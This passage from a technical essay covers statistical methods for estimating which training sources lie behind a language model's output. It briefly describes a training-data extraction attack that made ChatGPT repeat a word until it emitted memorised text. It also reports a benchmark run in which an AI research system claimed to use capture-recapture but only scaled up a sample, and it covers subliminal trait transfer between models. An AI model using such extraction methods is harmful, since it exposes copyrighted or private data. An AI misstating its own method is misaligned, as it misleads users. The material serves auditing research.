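In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) used Chao1 to estimate how many useful prompt fragments their search had not yet found. A fragment is a short instruction, such as "no filler words", that reliably improves a model's performance on a task. They then forecast how much the missing fragments would improve the best prompt. Forecasts made partway through a search were off by about 5%. In tests on past searches, the error was negligible up to eight fragments ahead.

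Spangher and colleagues caution that their estimate errs low and that the draws are not fully independent, because each search method produces its fragments in a batch. The estimate also applies only to fragments that their search methods could find. An auditor's estimate likewise applies only to the kinds of prompt sampled.

*Forking* (2026) uses Good-Turing to predict how often a familiar phrase will continue in a way that never followed it in the training data. The estimates closely tracked how this chance falls as the phrase becomes more frequent, but they were again too low overall. An auditor might still use such an estimate to compare two groups of outputs if the error is similar in both, though the results for GPT-Neo and Pythia show that even comparisons can fail.

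*UCS* (2026) uses a smoothed estimator to choose worked examples for a prompt, favouring sets for which it predicts many unseen types. It ignores very high counts and replaces negative forecasts with zero. These safeguards prevent absurd answers but don't make long forecasts accurate.

### Text too improbable to sample

The trials so far concern strings and facts that would eventually turn up in a model's output, but some memorised text practically never would. In their comparison of older and newer books, Cooper and colleagues scored each passage by the probability that Llama 3.1 70B, given 50 tokens, would continue with the next 50 exactly. They removed quotations of older text from the newer book and used its highest remaining score as the cut-off for counting a passage as memorised.

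The cut-offs were extremely low, from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹ depending on the book. The evidence of memorisation is weakest for passages just above the cut-off, but much of the text was far above it. When the team raised the cut-off for *The Da Vinci Code* by a factor of 100,000, the share of the book that counted as memorised fell only from 68.5% to 55.6%.

An auditor would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹. At a thousand attempts a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²⁷ would take a million times longer. These figures assume the auditor already has the book and starts each attempt with the right 50 tokens.

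Repeat counts can't reveal such passages, even indirectly. If a model had memorised a million passages, each with a 10⁻²⁷ chance of appearing per attempt, and the auditor made a billion attempts at each, the expected number of successes would be one trillionth. The passages would add no singletons or pairs, so every species estimate would be the same without them. Other ways of choosing a model's words can do better than plain sampling. Cooper's team cites one that recovers some low-probability passages with about as much computation as 20 samples, but it also starts from text the auditor already has.

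An auditor estimating the output share can safely ignore passages this improbable, because they add practically nothing to it. But they may be most of the evidence for a court trying to determine whether a model contains a copy of a book.

### What the estimators measured

In each trial, the researchers measured how quickly one way of sampling a model stopped producing new items. The estimates were accurate for the next few batches of output and gave a valid lower bound on the total, though often a very low one, but they did not measure everything the model had stored.

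They also gave no information about unidentified sources. For the open models, Nasr and colleagues counted a string only if they found it in the model's training data, which they had in full. GPT-Neo's 30 million strings all came from the Pile, so the share from unidentified sources was zero, however many strings remained to be found. KnowSum has the same limitation because its verification step discards any answer missing from the reference sources. An auditor who used it to count training sources would discard unmatched outputs at step two, before the estimation began.

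## Comparing overlapping lists of sources

Species estimators use a single sample, in which the auditor counts how often each known source recurs. An auditor with two incomplete lists can also check how much of one list is missing from the other.

Suppose a developer discloses 800 web domains that it used for training. An auditor traces the model's outputs to a general web archive, which covers many domains the developer didn't mention, and finds 300 domains this way. Of these, 200 are on the developer's list and 100 are not. Together the two lists name 900 different domains, and the auditor wants to know how many more the developer used.

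### Estimating from two lists

The developer's list of 800 domains includes two thirds of the traced domains. If it also includes two thirds of all the domains used, the total is 800 / (2/3) = 1,200, and 300 of those are on neither list.

Dulce Rubio, Kennedy and Jewell (2026), in *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates*, derive the general formula. Let N be the unknown total, n1 and n2 the lengths of the lists, and m the number of items on both. An item has a chance of about n1/N of being on the first list and n2/N of being on the second. If the lists are independent, the expected overlap is:

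N · (n1/N) · (n2/N) = n1 · n2 / N

Setting this equal to m gives the Lincoln-Petersen estimate:

N = n1 · n2 / m = 800 × 300 / 200 = 1,200

The derivation assumes that the population stays the same, that every item has the same chance of being on a given list, that being on one list doesn't affect the chance of being on the other, and that records are matched correctly. Only one of the two lists has to meet the equal-chance assumption, so a random sample of the real corpus would make an excellent second list.

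The estimate tends to be too high when the overlap is small. If lists of 20 and 15 sources share two, the estimate is 150. If they happen to share one instead, it is 300, and if they share three, it is 100. An overlap that is too small by one therefore raises the estimate much more than an overlap that is too large by one lowers it. In 1951 the statistician Douglas Chapman proposed a correction:

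N = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

For the short lists, this correction gives 167, 111 and 83 instead of 300, 150 and 100. It also works when the lists share nothing, where the original formula would divide by zero. With 200 shared domains, it lowers the total only from 1,200 to about 1,199.

The usual variance for Chapman's estimate is:

(n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)(n1 − m)(n2 − m) / ((m + 1)² (m + 2))

In the example the standard error is about 42 domains. The 95% interval for the total runs from 1,116 to 1,281, so the number missed is between 216 and 381 if all the assumptions hold.

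In *The Number of Scholarly Documents on the Public Web*, Khabsa and Giles (2014) used this approach with Google Scholar and Microsoft Academic Search. They estimated that at least 114 million English-language scholarly documents were on the web and that Google Scholar had nearly 100 million of them. "At least" is sensible because the two search engines are likely to find the same well-linked documents.

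### When being on one list makes the other more likely

The effect of dependence is easiest to see using odds. Of the 300 traced domains, 200 are disclosed and 100 are not, so the odds of disclosure are 2 to 1. Of the domains that tracing missed, 600 are disclosed and an unknown number are not. If disclosure and tracing are independent, the odds for missed domains are also 2 to 1, and the unknown number is 300. If traced domains have three times the odds of disclosure that missed domains have, the odds for missed domains are 2 to 3, and the unknown number is 900.

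Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, define this odds ratio (OR) for lists in general. With two lists, their definition gives:

missed by both = OR × (on list 1 only) × (on list 2 only) / (on both)

| Odds ratio | Missed by both lists | Total domains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 150 | 1,050 |
| 1 (independence) | 300 | 1,200 |
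| 3 | 900 | 1,800 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 3,900 |

The three counts are the same in every row: 200 domains on both lists, 600 only disclosed and 100 only traced. The auditor therefore can't use them to tell which row is correct. Longer lists would narrow the interval around 1,200, but they wouldn't move it towards 1,800 if that were the true total.

An odds ratio of 3 can arise solely from mixing domains that are easy to find with domains that are hard to find. Suppose the developer used 600 famous domains and 1,200 obscure ones. It disclosed two thirds of the famous ones and one third of the obscure ones, and tracing found half of the famous ones and none of the obscure ones. If disclosure had no effect on tracing within either group, the lists would contain 800 and 300 domains, with 200 in common, as in the example.

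An auditor who knows which domains are famous can make a separate estimate for each group. The estimate for the famous domains is 400 × 300 / 200 = 600, which is correct. The lists don't overlap for the obscure domains, so the auditor can't calculate a Lincoln-Petersen estimate, but does learn that tracing provides no information about that group. Dulce Rubio's team developed a more flexible version of this approach for cases where some of the grouping information is missing. They used three lists with demographic details to estimate that 59,441 people died in Gaza between October 2023 and June 2024, about 26% more than the official count.

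Early estimates of the web's size show how much these differences can matter. Paris, Paris and Baumann (2026), in *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections*, recount how Lawrence and Giles estimated the size of the indexable web in 1998 from the overlaps among six search engines. Lawrence and Giles called their figure a lower bound because the engines tended to find the same pages. In 2004 Dobra and Fienberg reanalysed the data with a model that allowed some pages to be easier to find than others, and their estimate was about 2.5 times as large.

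Paris and colleagues compare repeated crawls by one crawler, using 15 crawls of German university websites from 2013 to 2021. Pages disappear over time, so crawls further apart share fewer addresses. If each crawl covers a fraction c of the reachable pages, and a fraction α of pages survive each year, a crawl made t years later should contain c · αᵗ of the addresses in the earlier one. The team estimated α at 0.73 and c at 0.46, so crawls one year apart should share about 34% of their addresses, and crawls four years apart about 13%. Extending the fitted line back to a gap of zero gives the expected overlap of two independent crawls made at the same moment, which equals the coverage, 46%.

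A crawler that always starts from the same 150 or so domains may keep returning to the same pages. Paris and colleagues measure this tendency by how far each pair of crawls lies from the fitted line. If the tendency affected every pair equally, it would raise the whole line without moving any pair away from it, so they would not detect it and the true coverage could be below 46%.

Lists can also be negatively dependent, which makes the estimate too high. An author who cites a theorem by number has little reason to cite it by name too, so a program that searches for numbers and one that searches for names will find few citations in common. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, describe this problem in their earlier study of mathematics textbooks, where a search by name found only 21.4% of the citations by label. An auditor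 would have the same problem if a developer disclosed mainly licensed sources and trained the model not to reproduce them, because tracing would then find mostly undisclosed sources.

### Three or more lists

With a third list, the auditor can detect some of the dependence between the other two. Suppose the auditor also has a list of 288 domains named in court filings.

| | In the filings | Not in the filings |
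|---|---|---|
| Disclosed and traced | 100 | 100 |
| Disclosed only | 120 | 480 |
| Traced only | 20 | 80 |
| Neither | 48 | unknown |

The Lincoln-Petersen estimate of the total number of domains is 1,200 from disclosure and tracing, 1,047 from disclosure and court filings, and 720 from tracing and court filings. The last estimate is too low, because the three lists together already contain 948 domains. The tracing and court-filing lists must tend to include the same domains, perhaps because plaintiffs also trace outputs.

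Every count in the left column is now known, so the auditor can calculate the odds ratio between disclosure and tracing among domains in the filings, which is (100 × 48) / (120 × 20) = 2. If the odds ratio is also 2 among the other domains, the unknown number x satisfies (100 × x) / (480 × 80) = 2, so x = 768. The total is then 948 + 768 = 1,716, well above the 1,200 estimated from two lists.

This is the simplest case of a log-linear model, so called because it describes the logarithm of each count as a sum of effects. Let x1, x2 and x3 be 1 if a domain is on the corresponding list and 0 if it is not. Then:

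log(expected count) = a + b1·x1 + b2·x2 + b3·x3 + c12·x1·x2 + c13·x1·x3 + c23·x2·x3 + d·x1·x2·x3

The b terms describe how long the lists are, and the c terms describe dependence between pairs of lists. The d term describes how that dependence differs for domains on the third list. For a domain on no list, every term except a is zero, so the expected number of missed domains is eᵃ.

The model has eight unknown numbers, but the table has only seven counts. Statisticians usually set d to zero, which assumes that the odds ratio is the same in both columns. In general, K lists give 2ᴷ − 1 counts for 2ᴷ unknowns, and the usual solution is to drop the term that involves all K lists. This assumption is known as no highest-order interaction. With two lists, it is the same as independence.

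With three lists, the assumption is weaker than independence because it allows any pair of lists to be dependent, but it still can't be tested with the data. If the odds ratio among domains outside the filings were 6 instead of 2, the number of missed domains would be 2,304, but all seven observed counts would be the same.

Analysts often drop some of the c terms too, because a model with fewer terms gives less variable estimates. The data can test whether dropping a term is reasonable, but if the term matters, the estimate may be badly biased. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, recommend keeping every term the data can estimate, so that an analyst who assumes no highest-order interaction adds no other restrictions.

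Adding more lists doesn't necessarily make the assumption easier to defend. With four lists, the auditor has to assume that certain ratios of odds ratios are equal, and few people have any intuition about such ratios.

Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues show the consequences with data on civilian deaths in the Kosovo war. Four lists named 4,400 people killed between March and June 1999. Three lists came from interviews with refugees and one from exhumation reports. Assuming no highest-order interaction, they estimate 16,941 deaths, with a 95% interval from 5,304 to 28,579.

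The team preferred to assume that two of the interview lists were independent. The American Bar Association's list had 1,528 names, Human Rights Watch's had 685, and 108 names were on both. This gives an estimate of 1,528 × 685 / 108, or about 9,691, with an interval from 8,074 to 11,308. Both estimates come from the same four lists.

The case for independence is that the two organisations interviewed in similar regions, and neither tried to include or exclude witnesses who had already spoken to the other. But Human Rights Watch chose places to visit partly from reports of abuses, so a death on its list might be more likely to appear on the other list. To allow for this, the team repeated the calculation with an odds ratio of about 1.4, which raised the estimate to 12,942.

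### The assumption that data can't test

Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues use the term "identifying assumption" for a rule that links the observed counts to the unobserved one. Independence is one such rule, and the absence of a highest-order interaction is another. Two models can fit the observed counts equally well but give very different totals because they use different rules, so a good fit is no evidence that the total is right. The researchers advise choosing the rule from knowledge of how the lists were made, and publishing no estimate if no rule is defensible.

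The problem remains if some sources are easier to find than others, even when the lists are independent for each source. Link (2003), in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, showed that reasonable models can predict almost identical data from populations of very different sizes, so even a very large sample won't show which size is right.

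*Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (Link, 2004) gives examples in which different populations produce the same or nearly the same capture data but imply different numbers of missed animals. In the first, a biologist sets traps on six occasions and counts how many times each animal is caught. In one population, each animal's chance of capture on any occasion is between 0.9% and 76%, with all values equally likely. Another has three kinds of animal, with chances of 16%, 45% and 69%. Among the animals caught, the expected proportions caught once, twice and so on up to six times are exactly the same for both populations. If 100 animals are caught, about 22 were missed in the first population and about 15 in the second. In a second example, with five occasions and two common statistical distributions, the expected proportions are almost identical, but the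 estimates of the number missed are 83 and 156.

A lower bound is still possible in such cases. A version of Chao's formula for six occasions gives at least 10 missed animals in the first example, which is correct for both populations. The formula requires the six occasions to be independent for each animal, so it wouldn't be reliable for lists with entries copied from each other.

Some sources, like the private dataset in the earlier audit, have no chance of being on any list. Link notes that if a population includes animals that never enter traps, analysts can at best estimate the number that can be trapped. Analysts usually respond that they are "only estimating the observable portion of the population". That may be acceptable for fish, but an auditor is often most interested in the sources that the developer didn't disclose and no outsider can search.

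Suppose the developer in the first example also used 500 private databases that are in neither its own list nor the web archive. The three counts would still be 200, 600 and 100, so the estimate of the number missed would still be 300, when it should be 800. In the formula, those 500 databases have the same effect as an odds ratio of 2.7. An auditor can therefore allow for hidden sources by treating them as a form of dependence, but needs other evidence to decide how large the odds ratio could be.

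An auditor who can defend a range for the odds ratio can calculate a range for the number of missed domains. Odds ratios from 1 to 3 give between 300 and 900 missed domains, or very roughly 220 to 1,140 after allowing for chance. Sun's team works out such confidence intervals for two or more lists. With three or more lists, the auditor can limit the odds ratio between one pair, or limit the highest-order term. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) allows similar limits within groups of similar individuals. These ranges are wider than a standard interval, but the auditor can state the assumption behind them in one sentence, and an opponent can dispute it.

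### Checking ChatGPT's outputs against two collections

Nasr and colleagues compared two collections while extracting memorised text from ChatGPT, although they didn't use the comparison for capture-recapture. They made ChatGPT repeat a single word until it began producing other text, some of it memorised. They then searched for that text in a nine-terabyte corpus they had assembled from four public training datasets. They also searched the web for 494 of the outputs by hand, using Google. The corpus contained 70 of these, and the web search found 150.

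The corpus is largely web text, so the 70 probably lie within the 150. If they do, no output was found only in the corpus, and the estimated number missed by both is 80 × 0 / 70 = 0. A larger odds ratio would still give zero, because it only multiplies this estimate. If five of the 70 had been missing from the web results, the estimate would have been 85 × 5 / 65, or about 7.

The zero means only that the web search found every output that was also in the corpus. When one collection contains the other, comparing them isn't an independent check. Nor is the zero evidence about text that was never public, such as a licensed database that Google doesn't index. The other 344 outputs might include text from such sources, along with new compositions and nonsense, which ChatGPT often produced after it stopped repeating the word.

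The team had already tested whether a larger corpus would reveal more by repeating the search with random parts of the one they had. A sample of 200 gigabytes, about a fiftieth of the corpus, found slightly under 20% of the matches. A curve fitted to a quarter of the data predicted the result for the full corpus almost perfectly. The extended curve predicted that doubling the corpus would reveal about 20% more memorised text. They concluded that the corpus was large enough to give nearly tight estimates of how much of ChatGPT's output was memorised.

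For the 494 outputs, a 20% increase would bring the total to 84 matches, but the web search found 150, about twice as many as the corpus. The two results are compatible because Google covers far more than 18 terabytes of text. If matches grew by 20% with each doubling, a corpus would need about 160 terabytes to reach 150. The manual search also accepted near-verbatim copies, which may account for some of the difference. But the corpus was missing more than half of the outputs that a web search could match, even though the flattening curve had suggested that little remained to be found.

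The curve assumes, as Nasr and colleagues state, that any added text would resemble the text already in the corpus. Their four datasets cast doubt on this. RefinedWeb, with about one terabyte, produced the fewest matches, and the other datasets contained almost all of the matches from RedPajama's two terabytes. An auditor can use such a curve to decide whether to collect more text of the same kind, but not to estimate how much of the model's output comes from text of other kinds.

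### Errors in matching the lists

Before comparing lists, the auditor has to decide which entries refer to the same source. *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* (2024) describes two kinds of error in this step. Failing to link two records of the same item makes the overlap too small, so the lists seem to cover less than they do. Linking records of different items has the opposite effect. In the example, if 20 of the shared domains appeared under different addresses on the two lists, the auditor would count an overlap of 180, and the estimated number missed would rise from 300 to 413.

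Training documents are particularly prone to this problem because near-copies are so common. *Apodex Discovery* (2026), a collection of tests for AI research systems, includes a task in which the system must estimate how many unique documents a group of pretraining sources holds. The system can take only small samples and is instructed to use capture-recapture on the overlap between sources. In one run, it named capture-recapture as its method but only scaled up a small sample, without using the document fingerprints it had already downloaded. The corrected estimate was closer to the truth but still too high. Near-copies with different fingerprints could cause an overestimate, since they would count as separate documents and make the measured overlap too small.

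A list can also contain entries that don't belong on it. Takamatsu and colleagues measured the effect of such entries in a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written in the programming language Lean. Volunteers were trying to shorten the proof by deleting parts that nothing else used. The compiled files gave a complete list of which parts used which, so the team could test how well a simple text search would have done.

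Let C be the true number of uses, T the number that the search reports, and M the number of those that are correct. The precision of the search is M / T. With the complete list as one list and the search results as the other, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate is C · T / M. Dividing by the truth gives:

estimate / truth = T / M = 1 / precision

In a sample of 1,000 files, one part of the proof used a part from another file 74,660 times. A simple search reported 14,704 such uses, of which 12,025 were correct. This precision of 81.8% made the estimate 1.22 times the true value. A more careful search had a precision of 87.4%, and its estimate was 1.14 times the true value. The simple search found 16% of the real uses and the careful one 45%, but this difference did not affect the size of the overestimate. Because the counts were large, the interval for the simple search was very narrow, from 90,654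 to 91,930, and lay far above the true value.

The relation is exact when one list is complete. When both are incomplete, false entries inflate the estimated total by the same factor on average, if the lists are otherwise independent and no false entry appears on the other list. Suppose 30 of the 300 traced domains in the example are coincidental matches, and none of the 30 is disclosed. The precision is 90%, and the correct estimate is 800 × 270 / 200 = 1,080 domains instead of 1,200. The estimated number of domains on neither list falls by a larger proportion, from 300 to 210. The auditor can use matched controls to estimate roughly how many false matches to expect, and that figure belongs next to the estimated total.

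### A trial with a known total

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested log-linear estimates on a problem where the true number of actions was known. An AI agent worked through queues of tickets while three logs recorded its actions. Theodoro deleted entries from the logs in simulation, estimated the total number of actions from the remaining entries, and counted how often the 95% interval contained the true total.

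When Theodoro matched records exactly, by a unique identifier, the intervals contained the true value in 94.8% of trials in one setting and 94.6% in another, very close to the intended rate. These figures fell to 89.3% and 40.1% when he matched records by what each action did. Different actions with the same effect were then counted as one action recorded in several logs, and this false overlap appeared in the model as dependence between the logs.

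Coverage was worse still when the chance of losing a record depended on the action. Theodoro kept the matching exact but made losses a fifth more common for actions that one of the logs couldn't record. The intervals contained the true value in only 18.7% of trials, but they were hardly any wider than before, so nothing in the output indicated a problem. When these losses were four fifths more common, coverage rose to 90.7%, but only because the average interval grew from 39 actions wide to 1,903.

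In a further experiment, the logs lost records through real outages. Two of the logs lost entries in the same outages, and estimates based on those two alone contained the truth in only 10 of 277 runs. Theodoro also had a record of the system's final state, which missed actions for a different reason: later actions had undone or overwritten them. With that record included, the intervals contained the truth in 269 of the 277 runs, or 269 of 300 if the 23 runs Theodoro excluded for technical faults are counted as failures. The contrast is large, though it comes from a single test system. An auditor who compares two lists compiled from similar web crawls is in much the same position as someone using only the two logs with shared outages. A court-ordered disclosure and a set of traced outputs are more likely to miss different sources.

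Theodoro also tried limiting the odds ratio to a range instead of assuming independence. Intervals that assumed independence (an odds ratio of exactly 1) contained the true value in 250 of the 277 runs, and intervals that allowed any odds ratio from 1 to 1.5 did so in 271. Theodoro chose those limits after seeing the results, so the comparison doesn't show that an auditor could have picked good limits beforehand.

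### From missing domains to missing outputs

An estimate of 300 missing domains doesn't determine what share of outputs came from them. To estimate that share, the auditor has to compare lists of outputs. In the earlier audit with the regulator's collection, this comparison gave an estimate that 10% of outputs came from unidentified sources. The two collections together correctly matched 650 of the 1,000 outputs. If their matches were independent, about another 200 outputs had a source but matched neither collection.

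If the odds ratio is r, the number of outputs with a source is 650 + 200r. Of these, 750 come from the catalogue, so 200r − 100 come from unidentified sources. Unlike the number of domains, the number of outputs has a known limit of 1,000, so r can't be more than 1.75 and the unidentified share can't be more than 25%. The tracer's error rates had already given that ceiling without a second list. An odds ratio of 0.5 would make the unidentified share zero. The regulator's collection therefore narrows the 0–25% range only if the auditor can narrow the range of possible odds ratios.

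The most useful argument would be that r is at least 1, which would make 10% a floor. This is likely, because shared famous texts and shared tracer misses both raise r. Private datasets don't weaken the argument, because sources missing from both collections raise the odds ratio. The argument would fail if the regulator had deliberately collected texts missing from the catalogue.

Even then, chance can shift the estimate by eight or nine percentage points in either direction, so with 1,000 outputs the floor is barely above zero. Ten times as many outputs and tracer tests, with the same proportions, would raise the floor to about 7%. The floor also depends on the 50 outputs that matched only the regulator's collection. If eight of them matched by coincidence, the estimate would fall from 10% to 6%, so the auditor needs to run matched controls against that collection as well.

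## Why a network's behaviour does not divide neatly among sources

The estimates from repeat counts and overlapping lists depend on four assumptions: each output comes from one source, the shares of different sources add up, a source leaves recognisable text in the outputs it affects, and the model stays the same during sampling. These assumptions often fail for neural networks, so the estimates can be too high or too low.

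### Influence spread over thousands of documents

Measuring a single document's causal share by retraining takes a lot of computation, even on a tiny scale. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a test of 50 training passages on GPT-2 small, an early language model. Chance differences between training runs can hide the effect of a single passage, so the test used 50 random seeds. Each seed needed one model trained on all the passages and 50 models that each left out a different passage, so the whole test took 2,550 training runs.

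Influence functions estimate the same effect without retraining. The auditor chooses a number f that measures the behaviour, such as the probability of an evasive answer, and then needs three things:

1. The gradient q, which is how much f changes when each of the model's weights increases slightly.
2. The gradient gᵢ, which is how much the model's error on training document i changes with each weight.
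3. The Hessian H, which describes how sharply the average training error curves as the weights change.

For N training documents, the estimate is:

change in f after removing document i ≈ (1/N) · qᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

H⁻¹gᵢ / N is the estimated shift in the weights when the document is removed, and multiplying it by q gives the estimated change in behaviour. Suppose a one-weight model learns the average of ten numbers, which is 5, and one of the numbers is 14. Without the 14, the average is 36 / 9 = 4, so the true change is −1. If the error on each number is half its squared distance from the weight, the gradient for the 14 is 5 − 14 = −9. Both q and H are 1, so the formula gives −9 / 10 = −0.9.

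The formula works well here because the average is the exact point of lowest error, and the error rises in every direction from it. Networks usually meet neither condition. Developers tend to stop training before the error reaches its minimum, and the error often stays flat or falls in some directions. For a language model, H is also far too large to invert, so researchers approximate it.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested three approximations on GPT-2-type models that they had trained with and without sentences containing a particular grammatical construction. They measured how many of the ten sentences each method ranked as most influential contained the construction. For phrases like "there are few cars", up to 86% did. For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", at most 30% did, although a simple search for shared words reached 100%.

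Sentences that don't contain a grammatical construction may still influence how a model handles it. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ranked 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences by their influence on 15 grammatical phenomena. Among the 60,000 most influential sentences for each phenomenon, a median of 5.7% contained the construction itself, and the highest figure was 34.1%. The rest often had part of the structure. For example, one test used sentences like "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves", and an influential sentence for it was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has the reflexive pronoun but not the clause that separates the pronoun from its subject.

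To check the ranking, Dai's team took each phenomenon, removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that lacked the construction, about 2.5% of the corpus, and trained a new model from scratch. Accuracy fell further than when they removed random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. This happened for all 15 phenomena in all five models, with a median difference of about 12 percentage points. For the five phenomena with enough sentences containing the construction to compare, removing 60,000 of those lowered accuracy less than removing the sentences that lacked it. The models had only 67 million parameters, and the cut-off of 60,000 was the team's choice. Still, the retraining is good evidence that what a model learns about a rule can depend on thousands of sentences that don't show the rule.

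It is hard to give an output a single label when many documents influence it, and the labelling rule can make the estimate too low or too high. Suppose each output depends equally on 100 documents, and the catalogue contains 80% of the documents the developer used. One could reasonably say that 20% of the model's output comes from unidentified sources. An auditor who labels each output with its most influential catalogued document will get 0%. An auditor who counts every output with at least one unidentified contributor will get almost 100%, because the chance that all 100 documents are in the catalogue is 0.8¹⁰⁰.

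Estimates based on repeat counts have a more predictable error. If the 100 documents have nearly equal influence, choosing a single label is close to random, and in a large corpus most labels will appear only once, so the Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass will be close to 100%. The version of Good-Turing that allows several labels per output doesn't solve this, because influence scores fall off gradually and the auditor still has to choose a cutoff.

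### When removing a source changes nothing

Suppose the catalogue contains a set of sample dialogues in which an assistant evades questions, and an unidentified source contains another such set. The table shows how often the model gives evasive answers in two invented cases.

| Evasive dialogues in the training data | Either set is enough | The model needs both sets |
|---|---|---|
| Both sets | 30% | 30% |
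| Catalogued set only | 30% | 6% |
| Unidentified set only | 30% | 6% |
| Neither set | 6% | 6% |

If removing two sets of training data together lowers the rate of a behaviour by 24 points, their joint causal share is 24 points. When either set is enough to produce this effect, removing only one changes nothing, so the separate shares are both zero. When the model needs both sets, removing either one lowers the rate by 24 points, so the separate shares add up to 48.

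An auditor might ask the developer to remove the catalogued set and retrain, then credit whatever remains of the 24 points to unidentified sources. If either set is enough to produce the extra evasiveness, the unidentified set gets all 24 points, which is too high because removing it alone would change nothing. If the model needs both sets, the unidentified set gets zero, which is too low because removing it would end the extra evasiveness. The auditor can't tell from the result which case applies.

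Real training data probably overlaps a lot. As *Integrated Influence* (2025) points out, removing an example takes away only the information that no other example contains. Adding up influence scores doesn't solve this. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains that the scores add up only because the formula treats the model's response as a straight line, whereas the effects of actually retraining the model don't add up in this way.

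One correction to the ordinary scores adds a term for each pair of examples, which is large when both examples shift the weights in a similar way. For ten identical documents, the uncorrected estimate is ten times as large as for one, but the correction is a hundred times as large. If the uncorrected estimate for one document is 0.1 points and the correction is 0.05, the corrected estimate is 0.15 points for one document and 6 points for all ten, instead of the 1.5 points obtained by adding ten separate estimates. Ordinary scores therefore tend to underestimate the effect of removing a group of similar documents. In tests with six combinations of small models and datasets, the corrected scores matched the results of retraining substantially better. But the method needs the text of every document, so an auditor can't apply it to sources outside the catalogue.

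Removing whole documents can also be too crude a test. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues ranked training documents by their influence on a small model's toxic outputs. Dropping the top 10% reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half reduced it by 33% but noticeably damaged the model's general performance. Overlap between documents may explain part of this, but the scores also mixed toxic passages with common function words. When the team instead penalised small clusters of influential tokens during training, toxicity fell by a factor of four to ten. An auditor who tested only whole documents would have underestimated how much of the toxicity depended on identifiable text.

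### Sharing the credit with Shapley values

Game theory offers a way to divide a joint effect so that the parts add up. A source's Shapley value is its average contribution when the sources join the training data one at a time, taken over every possible order. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied it to training data. They show that it follows, up to a scaling constant, from three conditions. A source that never changes the result gets zero, sources that always contribute equally get equal values, and values for a sum of scores are the sums of the values for each score. With n sources, the value of source i is:

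φᵢ = (1/n) · Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over every set S of the other sources. V(S) is the rate of the behaviour after training on S, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. If either set of evasive dialogues is enough on its own, the first one added raises the rate by 24 points and the second adds nothing. If both are needed, the second raises it by 24 points. Each set gets 12 points in both cases, because each comes before the other in half of the possible orders.

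The values add up to 24 in both cases, but the auditor can't infer from them what removing a set would do. Filtering out the unidentified set would achieve nothing if either set is enough to cause the extra evasiveness, but would end it if both are needed. The values also depend on how the auditor divides the data into sources. Suppose either set is enough, and the auditor splits the catalogued set into two sources that are each sufficient. The three sources then get 8 points each, and the unidentified share falls from half to a third, although the training data is the same.

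Shapley values can also be negative. Ghorbani and Zou estimated Shapley values for patient records from 22 British health centres used to predict disease, and the Nottingham centre's value for colon cancer was clearly negative. When some sources have negative values, the values of the helpful sources can add up to more than 100% of the net effect.

The number of models needed to compute exact Shapley values grows exponentially with the number of sources. According to *ShapleyLaw* (2026), which studies multilingual training mixtures, K languages require 2ᴷ − 1 pretrained models. For the seven datasets in Llama 1's corpus, that would be 127 models, and for 20 sources it would be over a million. Ghorbani and Zou reduce this number by sampling random orders of sources and stopping once further sources barely change the result, but each step still requires training a model. *ShapleyLaw* uses far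 less compute by following a single training run and crediting each language with its part in reducing the error at each step. This measures contributions to that run, so it doesn't show what the model would have learned without a given language.

The auditor's main difficulty is missing data, which reducing the computation wouldn't fix. Even if the auditor treats the catalogue as one source and everything else as another, the formula requires a model trained only on everything else, and the auditor doesn't have that data.

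### Causes that leave no matching text

Some sources change a model's behaviour without supplying text that a tracer could match to that behaviour. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's unrelated output. The best-known case is the experiment with cats and number sequences, and *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that the original researchers also found the effect with computer code and written-out reasoning.

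Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, the effect disappeared when training adjusted all the student's weights instead of a small added set. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. One student, trained on numbers under a standard system prompt, named wolves as its favourite animal in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same prompt. Without a system prompt, it did so in 12.9% of answers, not far above the 8.9% for an untrained student.

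Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect when they adjusted all the weights of a small model, so LoRA isn't always necessary. They also found it between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs, though usually much weaker. When teacher and student started as the same Pythia model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any student in the control group, with a median gain of 35 points among them. When the models differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% of students exceeded every control, and the median gain was 0.8 points.

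Tang's team then generated new number sequences that matched how often the teacher used each number but were otherwise random. These kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Much of the signal can therefore lie in number frequencies across thousands of lines, so a tracer would find no single line that matches.

Ordinary prose can carry a trait too. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models learned from faithful paraphrases written by a biased teacher model. Their preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 points when the text was unrelated to dolphins and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference. A tracing method that compares meanings could misjudge the direction of the text's influence. None of these experiments measures how often commercial training passes on traits this way.

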